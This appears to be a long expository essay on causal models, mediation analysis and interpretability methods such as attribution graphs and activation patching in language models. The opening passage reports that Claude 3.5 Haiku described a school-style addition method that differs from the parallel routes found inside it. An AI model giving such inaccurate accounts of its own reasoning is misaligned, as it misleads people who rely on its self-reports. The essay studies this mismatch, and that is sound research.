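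A plausible account of how an AI model reached an answer can be far from what researchers find inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel routes, one of which estimates the size of the answer, in the low nineties, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The routes then combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

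A machine could add 36 and 59 by the school method, which gives the right answer for every sum, so checking the model's answer can't rule out that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn separately how to do the sums in its own activations.

To trace the routes, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest contributions as a graph. They then tested hypotheses from such graphs on the original model by suppressing or boosting groups of features and checking whether the later features and the output changed as expected.

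The method has serious limits. A graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer by different steps from the original. Where the two differ, the researchers add a correction term that makes the numbers match but doesn't explain the difference. They also hold fixed the network's attention, which moves information between words, so the graph doesn't show why the network moved information from one word and not another. Each graph covers a single prompt, and the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

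Machamer and colleagues allow for accounts of how something plausibly works, which fall between accounts of possible and actual mechanisms. The account of parallel routes probably belongs in this category. Unlike the school method, it is based on measurements inside the model, but it is partial and comes from studying a substitute for the model.

### Where philosophers of AI disagree

The most thorough example in the philosophical literature is a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Kästner and Crook use it to argue that methods from the life sciences work on neural networks, as does Rabiza. Chris Olah and colleagues first broke the task into smaller ones (decomposition). For each unit in the early layers, they generated the image that activated it most strongly, and they sorted the units into families, such as detectors of lines or of contrasts between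 colours. They then assigned the smaller tasks to these families (localisation) and followed the connections back to the input. Simple edge filters feed line detectors, and detectors of lines and rough curves feed the curve detectors.

The units might have been recognising particular curved objects, so the researchers also tested them on artificial shapes and found that they responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the steps they had identified (recomposition). The rebuilt detectors responded to images much as the originals did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test of the explanation. On its own, the rebuilding shows only that the proposed steps could detect curves, just as Watson's holes could have ordered amino acids. There is a strong case that InceptionV1 itself works this way because the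 researchers had also read the steps from its weights.

Some philosophers doubt that a neural network is a mechanism at all. Most networks are mathematical specifications that ordinary chips carry out as matrix arithmetic, rather than physical units joined by wires, and a strict mechanist wants an explanation to include every causally relevant part, including the hardware. Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some structural details. This seems reasonable for the lender's question, because the model would refuse the applicant on any chip that did the arithmetic correctly. But a sketch in the sense of Machamer and colleagues can also contain black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill. "The model somehow detects the applicant's race" contains one, and it is a much more serious omission than the hardware.

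Researchers disagree more sharply over whether each network has one correct breakdown into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. An account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, not just its outputs, match the network's activations at each layer. They argue that it would be a miracle if a network predicted new cases so well without capturing real structure in the world, and they apply the same reasoning to an account that predicts the network's activations so well without capturing the network's structure.

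Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true way to divide a system into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, the tool that Tripathy and Buckmann used. In one Anthropic study, researchers used the tool to turn 512 units into more than 4,000 features, and could make the set coarser or finer by changing a setting. Williams and colleagues think different sets may suit different purposes, whereas many researchers see the variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features.

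The no-miracles argument gives some reason to think that a successful account has captured something real. It doesn't show that only one account can succeed, since a coarse description and a fine one may both predict the same activations. But pluralism also has limits, because two accounts that contradict each other on whether the lender's model uses race can't both be right, even if they serve different purposes.

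Opinions also differ on how much of a large network anyone will be able to explain. Kästner and Crook want accounts of whole systems, because they think only these will let people anticipate failures in new situations. They point out that the same patterns recur many times within a network, so the network is less complex than its number of weights suggests. Rabiza is more cautious. The curve detectors involve about 50,000 of InceptionV1's five to six million weights, and in some networks each part may depend so heavily on the others that no breakdown covers more than a small region.

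Networks may also use concepts that people have no words for. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent the words as they go, as biologists have often done. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question whether people could understand every concept that matters to a network's behaviour. If people cannot understand some of those concepts, a network could have a definite mechanism that no human can follow.

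## How structural causal models represent mechanisms

A structural causal model puts Woodward's account of mechanisms into equations. According to Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, such a model consists of:

- background variables, which factors outside the model determine;
- modelled variables, whose values the model accounts for;
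- one equation for each modelled variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The equation for the variable Vᵢ has the form

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the modelled variables that directly cause Vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for the relevant background. The arrow replaces the equals sign because the equation works in only one direction. Algebra lets us calculate a room's temperature from the position of a thermometer's needle, but pushing the needle doesn't warm the room.

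Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with an invented disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to it, and there are three equations:

- **Symptom.** Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure. Nobody else does.
- **Drug.** Doctors give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and to nobody else, except that in one case in ten they do the reverse.
- **Survival.** With the drug, resistant patients live and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients live, and 30% of the others.

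The percentages come from the four background variables. One is the patient's resistance, and the other three act like weighted coin flips, one for each equation. Once we fix all four for a particular patient, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

In this population, 74% of patients who take the drug live, compared with 32% of those who don't. Suppose a health official orders doctors to give the drug to everyone. To work out the result, we replace the drug equation with "drug ← 1" and leave the other two equations and the background distribution unchanged. The survivors are then exactly the resistant patients, who make up 25% of the population. If we write "drug ← 0" instead, 40% live. The drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average, although those who take it do much better than those who don't.

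The two comparisons differ because doctors mostly give the drug to resistant patients, the only people it helps. Deleting the doctors' equation breaks the link between resistance and treatment. (The doctors' own rule is better than either order, since it keeps 44% of patients alive.)

The technique of replacing an equation is older than Pearl's work. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to economists of the 1940s, and two later writers called it "wiping out" an equation.

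### Toasters, carburettors and modularity

Bareinboim and colleagues follow Pearl in calling each equation a mechanism. Each equation describes a process that determines the value of one variable, and they assume this process stays the same unless someone intervenes on it directly. The forecast of 25% survival depends on that assumption. If hospitals had to dilute the drug to treat everyone, the survival equation would change along with the drug equation, and the forecast would be wrong.

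Modularity is the assumption that each mechanism can change without disturbing the others. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright denies that all causal systems have it. In *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001), she argues against a version in which every effect has a cause that can change it independently of everything else. In her example of a toaster, heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit and releases a lever, and the lever pushes up the rack that holds the toast. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing in a working toaster can move the rack without the lever. Cartwright also argues that if causation always required modularity, it would be impossible to build a bomb that can't be defused.

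She later made a similar point about a car's carburettor, in which the shape of one chamber helps determine several causal relations. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one relation changes the others too.

In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (Pearl, 2007), a review of Cartwright's book, Pearl replied that an intervention overrides an equation and doesn't have to alter the process behind it. Nobody can change g, the acceleration due to the Earth's gravity, for one falling object and not another, but anyone can stop one object while the other keeps falling. In the carburettor, an engineer could use a regulator to fix the flow of fuel at one point without changing the chamber. Even where no such device exists, Pearl argues, we can replace the equation on paper, and researchers can often infer the quantity this defines from experiments they are able to run.

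The reply works well for the carburettor but less well for the toaster. We can write "rack ← down" and calculate what the circuit would do if the lever moved anyway. But no test on an intact toaster could check the answer, and a toaster without the bolt is a different machine. Pearl accepts that it is a separate question whether such quantities correspond to physically possible changes. So being able to replace an equation on paper doesn't show that the equation describes a separate part of the system.

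A tester can overwrite any activation in a neural network and let the rest of the network run as usual, much as a hand can stop one falling object and not the other. But many networks reuse their weights. A language model applies the same weights to every word in its input, so changing one weight changes many equations at once, as reshaping the carburettor's chamber does.

### The ladder and the two coins

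The first two rungs of Pearl's ladder correspond to the two comparisons in the drug example. Association compares patients who happened to take the drug with those who didn't, and intervention compares giving it to everyone with giving it to no one. Interventional questions usually look forward, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) puts it, while counterfactual questions look back at something that has already happened. An example of a counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died.

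A structural causal model answers such a question in three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the background variables for this case.
2. Replace the equation of the variable we want to change.
3. Recalculate the outcome with the same background.

Hardly any of the untreated patients who died were resistant, so only about 2% of them would have lived with the drug. Only about 11% of the untreated patients who survived would also have survived with the drug. No experiment could produce these figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients.

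Researchers can use a fully specified model to answer questions on all three rungs, but they rarely have one. They have data, and the same data can fit models that give different answers about individuals. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) gives a small example. X and U are fair coins, and we see X but not U. In model 1, Y = U. In model 2, Y = X XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

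| | Model 1: Y = U | Model 2: Y = X XOR U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 if we set X to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 if we set X to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| We observe X = 1 and Y = 1, so U must be | 1 | 0 |
| Y if X had been 0 in this case | **1** | **0** |

Observation can't distinguish the models either, because all four combinations of X and Y are equally common in both. Setting Y directly doesn't help, because it replaces the only equation on which the models differ. Emadi shows that no number of experiments that set X, Y or both can tell the models apart. With many independent pairs of this kind, one yes-or-no question remains open for each pair.

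Suppose X is a treatment and Y is survival. In model 1, the treatment does nothing, and half the patients live and half die whether or not they receive it. In model 2, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. A perfect randomised trial would give the same result for both models and show no average effect.

A person can respond to a treatment in only four ways: live regardless, die regardless, live only with it, or live only without it. If the trial finds no average effect, the last two groups must be the same size, but together they could make up any share of the population, from none to all of it. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) points out that this kind of ambiguity typically remains even when researchers know the causal graph.

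Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that this situation is typical. For almost every structural causal model, another model gives the same answers on a lower rung and different answers on a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the same kind won't settle the higher-rung answers, but an assumption can. If doctors know that a treatment never kills anyone, they can conclude from a trial with no average effect that it never saves anyone either. Experiments alone can settle some counterfactuals, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies which ones.

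The same ambiguity can affect lending decisions. Suppose a lender's model decides borderline applications partly by a random draw, U, and X records which of two districts the applicant lives in. An auditor finds a 50% approval rate in both districts. This result is consistent with model 1, in which the district is irrelevant, and with model 2, in which every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had lived in the other district.

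The lender can find out which model is right by rerunning an application with the other district and the same random draw, if the software recorded the draw. An auditor who sees only approval rates can't do this.

### What an equation leaves out

Even when the lender knows that model 2 is correct, it doesn't know which steps its software uses to compute X XOR U. Programs A and B, which flag incomplete files, both compute this function, so they have the same equation in a model whose only variables are the letter, the payslip and the flag. To tell the programs apart, the modeller has to add their internal steps as variables.

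Each new variable then needs its own equation, which is another black box. In the nerve cell that Machamer and colleagues describe, a correct equation could have the pore open when the voltage inside the cell rises far enough. It would predict the result of every experiment on the voltage without including the rotation of the protein's corkscrew-shaped part. A biologist could add the rotation as a variable between the voltage and the pore, and then add the forces that cause it. Bareinboim and colleagues note that a whole structural causal model can be a high-level summary of differential equations, which describe continuous change.

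The equations also don't represent where things happen or how long they take. If two programs make the same decisions but check income and debts in a different order, the model shows the order only if somebody adds a variable for it, such as the time of each check. Leaving out location can make it hard to tell which variables an action affects directly. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, imagine a box with several knobs and several dials that show voltages. If turning a knob moves two dials, the knob may act directly on both voltages, or it may act directly on only one, which then changes the other. To decide between these, we would already have to know how the voltages affect one another, which is what we wanted to find out.

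Engineers can sometimes avoid the circularity by looking inside a machine, because touching one part doesn't directly affect a distant part. This doesn't help with variables that have no location, such as a country's gross national product, and economists may never agree on which policies act on national product alone.

Structural causal models also have trouble with levels of organisation. Their arrows represent causes, so they have no natural way to represent a whole alongside the parts that make it up. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which always add up to 24. An extra hour of work has to come out of something else as a matter of arithmetic, not through a causal process inside the person. This is closely related to Baumgartner and Gebharter's complaint that nobody can intervene on remembering without also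 directly changing some of the brain's parts.

### A network whose equations are all known

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) explains how a neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model. The modelled variables are the layers and the output. The background variables are the input and any random draws made during the run. The equations are the layers' arithmetic, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁).

Anyone with the weights can therefore answer questions on every rung. Feeding the network a sample of inputs and recording what it does gives associations. Overwriting an activation is an intervention. Repeating a run with one change, while keeping the input and random draws otherwise the same, gives a counterfactual. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns people who have data from a system but not its equations, so it doesn't prevent any of this.

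A network's equations don't determine which quantities a causal model should use as variables. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the next layer adds them to output 4. One researcher treats the two activations as the variables. Setting the first to 0 lowers the output to 1, and setting the second to 0 lowers it to 3, so the researcher concludes that both matter. Another researcher uses the sum of the activations (4) and their difference (2), which contain the same information because either pair can be calculated from the other. Setting the difference to 0 while keeping the sum at 4 makes both activations 2, and the output is still 4, so in this description only the sum affects the output.

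Both researchers have a correct structural causal model of the same arithmetic, and neither has made an experimental mistake. Janzing and Garrido Mejia make the same point about a mechanical device whose arms and hinges are visible through a window. We could describe its state by the positions of the hinges or by the angles of the arms. Whether a knob acts on one variable or several depends on which description we choose, even though we can see the arms and hinges.

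The researcher also has to choose how coarse or fine the variables are. A variable can be a single unit, a whole layer made up of thousands of numbers, or a group of units across several layers that stands for something like "estimated house price". Coarse variables can hide differences that matter once someone intervenes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of "today's temperature", which could mean the temperature of the air around one sensor or the average for a region. The two are normally similar, but they differ if someone holds a lighter under the sensor. Only the regional average has much influence on tomorrow's weather.

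Karimi proposes choosing the level of detail that is useful to the person asking. A perfect model of individual pixels, for instance, would explain little to someone who thinks in terms of objects. This is sensible advice about how fine the variables should be, but the network may not contain the variables that person finds useful. A lender would find it useful to explain the refusal by saying that the postcode affected an estimated house price, which then affected the decision, but the network may never estimate a house price. Researchers check whether a simple account matches the network by comparing interventions on the account with matching interventions on the network, which is the subject of causal abstraction.

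### Is explaining AI a causal problem throughout?

In a position paper from March 2026, Karimi makes a much broader claim about explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable. Karimi thinks a system's structural causal model is the true explanation against which methods can be measured, and that every request for an explanation is a causal question "in disguise". Many people think there is no such standard, and blame its absence for the field's competing methods and definitions, which are so numerous that there are now surveys of the field's surveys.

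Karimi sorts these requests into six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the AI model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a single decision and why that decision would have differed if the input had been different. He matches each pair to one of the ladder's three rungs and offers two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The second is that it is necessary, because any model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the background variables, will get at least one of the six wrong.

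The theorems prove less than this suggests. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true structural causal model, so having that model is unsurprisingly sufficient. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different models under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which leaves very little to prove. This assumption is also false for structural causal models in general. For example, with the fair coin U, the equations Y = U and Y = NOT U are different, but the two models give the same probabilities for every observation, intervention and counterfactual that involves X and Y.

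Anyone who downloads an open neural network has its true structural causal model at the level of individual activations. By the sufficiency theorem, that person can already answer questions about how the network's internal mechanisms work, and should not need explainable AI. In practice, they are in the same position as the lender with the complete printout. Karimi says that people can't follow billions of low-level variables and need more abstract ones, but also that no single division into variables is correct for everyone. If so, the ground truth that is supposed to unite the field doesn't cover the choice of variables, which is one of the things researchers disagree about most.

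Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are empty, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers rarely reach but can use to judge their methods. He admits that he is exchanging one hard problem for another, since discovering causal models from data is often infeasible. He also grants that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases, and that structural causal models aren't the only framework for causal questions.

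The paper is more convincing as a way to find out what a particular method measures. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while a question about feature weights is about the AI model, so the two need different causal models. The team that studied pneumonia patients avoided a dangerous mistake by noticing this kind of difference. Karimi also uses causal reasoning to identify a weakness in LIME, which varies each input feature separately. This can create applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a very low income and a huge income tax bill, and the scores then partly reflect how the model treats them.

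Every explanation of an AI system plausibly involves causal questions. The stronger claim, that the true causal model would answer all of them, holds only if someone has already chosen the variables and the answers don't have to be understandable to people.

### Whether people explain things this way

Karimi also discusses whether structural causal models suit human explanation at all. People understand the physical world in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction. They ask questions like "What if this object hadn't been there?", which is hard to express as setting a variable to a value, because an absent object has no position or speed. Someone judging an accident may ask what would have happened if a reasonable person had been in charge, and the answer depends on a standard of conduct that no equation in the model contains. Karimi suggests adding more abstract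 layers to the models, but acknowledges that critics may prefer other tools, such as simulations inspired by physics.

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) show in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* that a computer can turn a structural causal model into an ordinary sentence. Their example is Hans, a fictional 93-year-old whose mobility score is 26.2, against an average of 35.6. In the model, age affects eating habits and health, eating habits affect health, and health affects mobility. To explain the low score, the algorithm works backwards from effects to causes. At each step it checks whether the cause has an unusually high or low value, whether that value would push the effect in the observed direction, and which cause has the strongest influence. The resulting explanation is that Hans moves badly because his health is bad, mostly because of his age and despite his good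 diet.

Zečević and colleagues claim only that structural causal models can represent parts of how people think, not that people carry such models in their heads. Their algorithm has a great advantage because all four variables are everyday concepts and a person has already drawn the arrows between them. Without such concepts, it couldn't turn the raw activations of a lender's neural network into a sentence that would help a loan applicant.

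## Dividing an effect among the routes that carry it

Hans's age affected his health partly by changing what he ate and partly in other ways. Mediation analysis tries to work out how much of an effect travels along each route. A variable on one of these routes, such as Hans's eating habits, is called a mediator.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) takes a simpler example from a 1957 paper by the statistician William Cochran. Researchers fumigate the soil, and the yield of oats goes up. Fumigants kill eelworms, which attack the crop, so the better harvest may be due to fewer eelworms. But a fumigant could also help in other ways, such as leaving more nitrogen in the soil. Comparing treated plots with untreated ones measures the total effect through all routes combined.

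### Direct and indirect effects

Let X be 1 for a plot that gets the fumigant and 0 for one that doesn't, and let M be 1 if the eelworms are gone and 0 if they are still there. Write Y(x, m) for the yield when someone sets the fumigant to x and the eelworms to m, and M(x) for the state of the eelworms when someone sets only the fumigant. The total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland began the formal study of how to divide it in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave general definitions of three quantities:

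- The controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the effect of the fumigant when a researcher holds the eelworms at a chosen level m.
- The natural direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the effect of the fumigant when the eelworms stay as they would have been without it.
- The natural indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the effect of changing the eelworms as the fumigant would have changed them, but without using the fumigant.

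There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct route has no variable to hold fixed. Holding the number of eelworms fixed blocks only the route through them.

Controlled and natural direct effects help answer different questions. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the drug's controlled direct effect, both with aspirin and without it. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would then take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, the drug has a controlled direct effect with aspirin but no natural direct effect.

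### Nine sacks of oats

Suppose the extra yield of a plot, in sacks, is

Y = 2X + 3M + 4XM,

and the fumigant always removes the eelworms, so M = X. The extra nitrogen adds 2 sacks even when eelworms have damaged the roots, and removing the eelworms adds 3. Healthy roots also take up more of the extra nitrogen, so the two changes together add another 4.

| | Eelworms present (M = 0) | Eelworms gone (M = 1) |
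|---|---|---|
| No fumigant (X = 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Fumigant (X = 1) | 2 | 9 |

The fumigant moves a plot from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so its total effect is 9 sacks. The natural direct effect is 2 sacks and the natural indirect effect is 3. The remaining 4 sacks, which statisticians call an interaction, appear only when both routes operate, so they belong to neither route alone.

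We could also count the 4 sacks towards either route. If we start with a treated plot and put the eelworms back, the yield falls from 9 to 2, so the eelworm route seems to account for 7 sacks. The controlled direct effect also depends on the eelworms: it is 2 when they are present and 6 when they are gone. Imai and colleagues show that the total always equals the direct effect under one treatment condition plus the indirect effect under the other, which here gives 2 + 7 or 6 + 3. Both sums are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the increase came from killing eelworms. There would be one without the 4XM term, because the effects of the two routes would then simply add up.

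In fields with no further intervention, M always equals X, so yields of 2 and 3 never occur. Records from these fields fit Y = 9X, in which eelworms don't matter, as well as they fit Y = 9M, in which only eelworms matter. To tell the equations apart, a researcher has to remove the eelworms without fumigating, or put them back after fumigating.

### Routes that cancel

Pearl also discusses a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy causes thrombosis too, so the pill also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies. Let X be 1 if a woman takes the pill and M be 1 if she avoids a pregnancy, and measure the change in her risk as

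Y = 3X − 3M,

with M = X. The natural direct effect is 3, the natural indirect effect is −3, and the total effect is zero. A trial that measured only the total would find the pill harmless. But a woman who wouldn't have become pregnant anyway would get the full 3 points of extra risk, since the pill doesn't change M for her.

Changing both inputs together revealed the hidden causes for the applicant with a low income and high debts. Here there is only one input to change, and its effect stays hidden until someone holds the mediator fixed. A popular procedure for mediation analysis, which the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986, begins by checking for a total effect. Anyone who followed it here would find none and stop at the first step. Imai and colleagues point out that the check is unnecessary because an effect can be hidden in this way.

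### What randomising the treatment leaves open

Researchers can estimate natural direct and indirect effects from ordinary data if an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. Let W stand for characteristics that people had before the treatment, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". In the version that Imai and colleagues use, the assumption has two parts:

- Among people with the same W, the treatment is as good as random: {Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | W.
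- Among people with the same W and the same treatment, the mediator is as good as random: Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, W.

Randomly assigning the treatment guarantees the part of sequential ignorability about the treatment, but not the part about the mediator. Imai and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a well-known experiment from 1997. Researchers randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news broadcasts that were identical except for a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. On a seven-point scale, students who saw the public-order version were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan's speeches and rallies, although the confidence interval included zero. If sequential ignorability holds and the treatment and mediator don't interact, 0.51 points of that difference came from students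 attaching more importance to public order.

However, the researchers assigned the broadcasts, not the attitudes. A student's political ideology could affect both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan, whichever version the student saw. Ideology would then confound the relationship between the mediator and the outcome, and the 0.51 would be wrong.

Randomizing the mediator as well as the treatment would reveal controlled direct effects. Natural effects also depend on what each person's mediator would have been under the other treatment, and Robins and Greenland noted that learning this would require testing the same people twice. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, add that no experiment can enforce the part of the assumption about the mediator, so researchers have to rely on expert knowledge of the mechanism, even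 though they usually use mediation analysis to learn about that mechanism.

Researchers can't test the assumption with the data either. An expression like Y(0, M(1)) stands for the outcome a person would have without treatment if the mediator took the value it would have with treatment. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. Imai and colleagues prove that in the standard linear model, without the part of the assumption about the mediator, the data are compatible with an indirect effect of any size, positive or negative.

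Dividing the effect is also difficult when the treatment affects a confounder. Suppose the fumigant also kills weeds, which shelter eelworms and compete with the oats. Plots with few weeds will then have few eelworms and good harvests, even if the eelworms do no harm. The usual remedy is to compare plots with equally many weeds. But the fumigant reduces eelworms partly by killing weeds, so this comparison removes some of the effect that researchers want to divide. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that the natural effects then can't be determined without further assumptions, even if researchers record the confounder. It would help to assume that the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator, but critics have called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

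Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. For the news experiment, Imai and colleagues use the correlation ρ between the other influences on the students' attitudes and the other influences on their tolerance. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The estimated indirect effect keeps its direction unless ρ falls below −0.68, though it stops being statistically significant at about −0.49. An ideology that increased both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan would make ρ positive, so it wouldn't overturn the finding, but a trait that increased one and reduced the other might make ρ negative enough to do so. The analysis doesn't establish the true value of ρ, and it doesn't cover confounders that the treatment affects.

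### The same sentence, run again

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to apply mediation analysis to the internal parts of language models. They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, about 93.

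They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by running the "nurse" sentence with that neuron's activation copied from the "man" sentence. They measured the direct effect by running the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. Researchers now usually call this kind of copying activation patching.

These two runs give Y(0, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe in a patient. Researchers can compute each with one extra run of the network, so they don't need to assume sequential ignorability. A confounder that the input affects isn't a problem either, because they set the mediator directly and don't have to adjust for whatever influenced it. They only have to estimate the average over sentences, which still depends on the sentences they choose.

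Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried most of the effect. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The researchers also studied attention heads, the parts that move information between words, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changing "she" to "he". Changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing every head.

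### Choosing the mediator

Researchers can set any activation, but they still have to choose which ones to treat as the mediator. In an example from Imai and colleagues, the treatment is a parent's decision to vaccinate a child against H1N1 flu. A virologist would choose antibodies as the mediator, but a social scientist might choose the consent form, because reading about the risks could discourage parents from getting the second dose, making flu more likely. Both lie between the decision and the outcome, so choosing between them requires a theory of what matters.

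Vig and colleagues found that single neurons had their strongest effects in the word representations and the first layer, while attention heads had theirs in the middle layers. The two analyses used different sentences, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a reader who saw only one of them could get the wrong idea of where gender bias is located.

A badly chosen mediator can also carry the whole effect and still be uninformative. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, all of the input's influence passes through every layer. If we choose an entire layer as the mediator, the natural indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero, for any behaviour in any such network.

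### Interactions inside networks

A gap like the leftover 4 sacks also appears in language models. When Vig and colleagues changed all the neurons in the smallest standard GPT-2 together, the average effect was 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time added up to only 4.0. Some of this gap comes from measuring effects as proportions. Two changes that each double a ratio have an effect of 1 each, but together they quadruple the ratio, which is an effect of 3. Whether an interaction appears, and how large it is, can depend on the scale.

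For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They prove that an interaction must be small if the change in the input (here a small one, swapping one pronoun) barely moves the mediator or the rest of the network, or if the later computation is close to linear.

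With larger changes, the interaction can determine which parts of a network look important. Researchers can copy a head's activation from the original run into the altered run, which corresponds to the 3 sacks, or from the altered run into the original, which corresponds to the 7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both ways and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the smallest standard GPT-2, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired sentences differ by one word. Another task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correlation on this task was 0.509 when the altered sentences repeated no name. In a larger GPT-2, it fell to 0.15 on the names task.

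The two methods can give very different results for the same head. The outcome was the score gap, meaning the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For one head that helps copy the right name to the output, inserting its activation from the original sentence into the altered run raised the gap by 2.58, while replacing its activation in the original run lowered the gap by only 0.29. Heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when their activations were inserted alone and a clear effect when they were replaced in the original run. A researcher who used only one method would underrate one group or the other.

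Whole groups of heads can interact as well. An earlier study had identified 26 heads as the circuit for the names task, meaning the part of the network responsible for it. The score difference fell by 4.75 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of those 26 heads, but by only 3.68 when they replaced the activations of all 144. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was disabled, so no single number could describe their contribution.

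Some pairs of parts interact very little. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested pairs of heads from the same circuit by measuring all four cells of a table like the one for the oats. This requires runs that change both heads together, or change the earlier head while holding the later one fixed. Researchers omit these runs when they patch one head at a time. In a typical case, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest deviation in a typical case was 17.4%. The result shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost by simple addition. It doesn't show whether the earlier head influences what the later one produces, because the researchers fixed the later head's output.

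### Combinations that never occur

The runs that measure direct and indirect effects combine an activation from one sentence with the rest of the network's state from another. Perhaps no single sentence produces that combination, just as no field had both treated soil and live eelworms without further intervention. If so, the runs show how the network responds to a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

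Using a value that the mediator takes for some input reduces the problem, but that value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state. Some researchers instead replace an activation with its average over many inputs, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that no input produces such an average.

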